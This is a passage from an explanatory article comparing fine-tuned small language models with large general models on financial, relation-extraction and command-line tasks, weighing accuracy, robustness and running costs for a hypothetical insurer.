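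| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

The last row shows accuracy, and the others show *F1*, a score out of 100 that falls if a model misses correct answers or adds wrong ones.

GPT-4 beat the specialist financial model on four of the five tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been larger, and it may also have seen some of the tests in training, since they were public. But the small models trained for a single task did clearly better on headlines and names, although they did much worse on questions that required calculation. Training on a lot of text from the right industry helped less than training on examples of the exact task.

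*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) reports a similar result for small models trained to identify how two people, places or things in a text are related, such as a person and their place of birth. On general texts, GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66, while the best of the models with under a billion parameters reached 0.83. In a separate trial on fiction, the improvement came from training on examples with correct answers, and first training the model on more literary text without labels brought no useful improvement.

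The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on many labelled cases, while the large models received a minimal prompt with no examples and did not reason before answering. Christou and Tsoumakas say the result doesn't mean small models are intrinsically stronger. The small model's lead was also largest on fiction labelled by GPT-4o, where it could have learned GPT-4o's labelling patterns. On biographical texts labelled by people, it led by 0.92 to 0.83. A fair test for the insurer would compare a fine-tuned small model with a large one that has all 60 definitions and several coded letters in its prompt.

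Fine-tuned models can fail badly when the text or task changes. The program that found names in financial agreements scored 83 after training on similar agreements, but an otherwise identical program trained on general text scored 17. If the insurer adds a 61st code or changes a definition, it may have to retrain its model, whereas it could edit a prompt in a few minutes.

Small models are also less dependable on varied work. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, tested nine models with up to 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned some of them, and found only a subset suitable for narrow, structured jobs. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, report that small models still lag behind leading models on command-line tasks. They separate three abilities that could contribute to this gap: finding a solution at all, recognising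 a correct solution among several attempts, and judging the chance of success in advance. The insurer's model would need the third ability if it were to pass doubtful letters to a clerk.

The saving from a smaller model depends mostly on the volume of work. *Exstill* (2026), a chip maker's paper, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Suppose a large model costs the insurer 2 cents a letter, or $7,300 a year, and a small one costs a twentieth as much. Switching would save about $6,900 a year, which might not cover the cost of an engineer's time to train and maintain the small model. A company with 100,000 letters a day would save about $690,000 a year. For the insurer, a better reason to fine-tune would be to reach 95% accuracy if better rules and examples had failed to do so.
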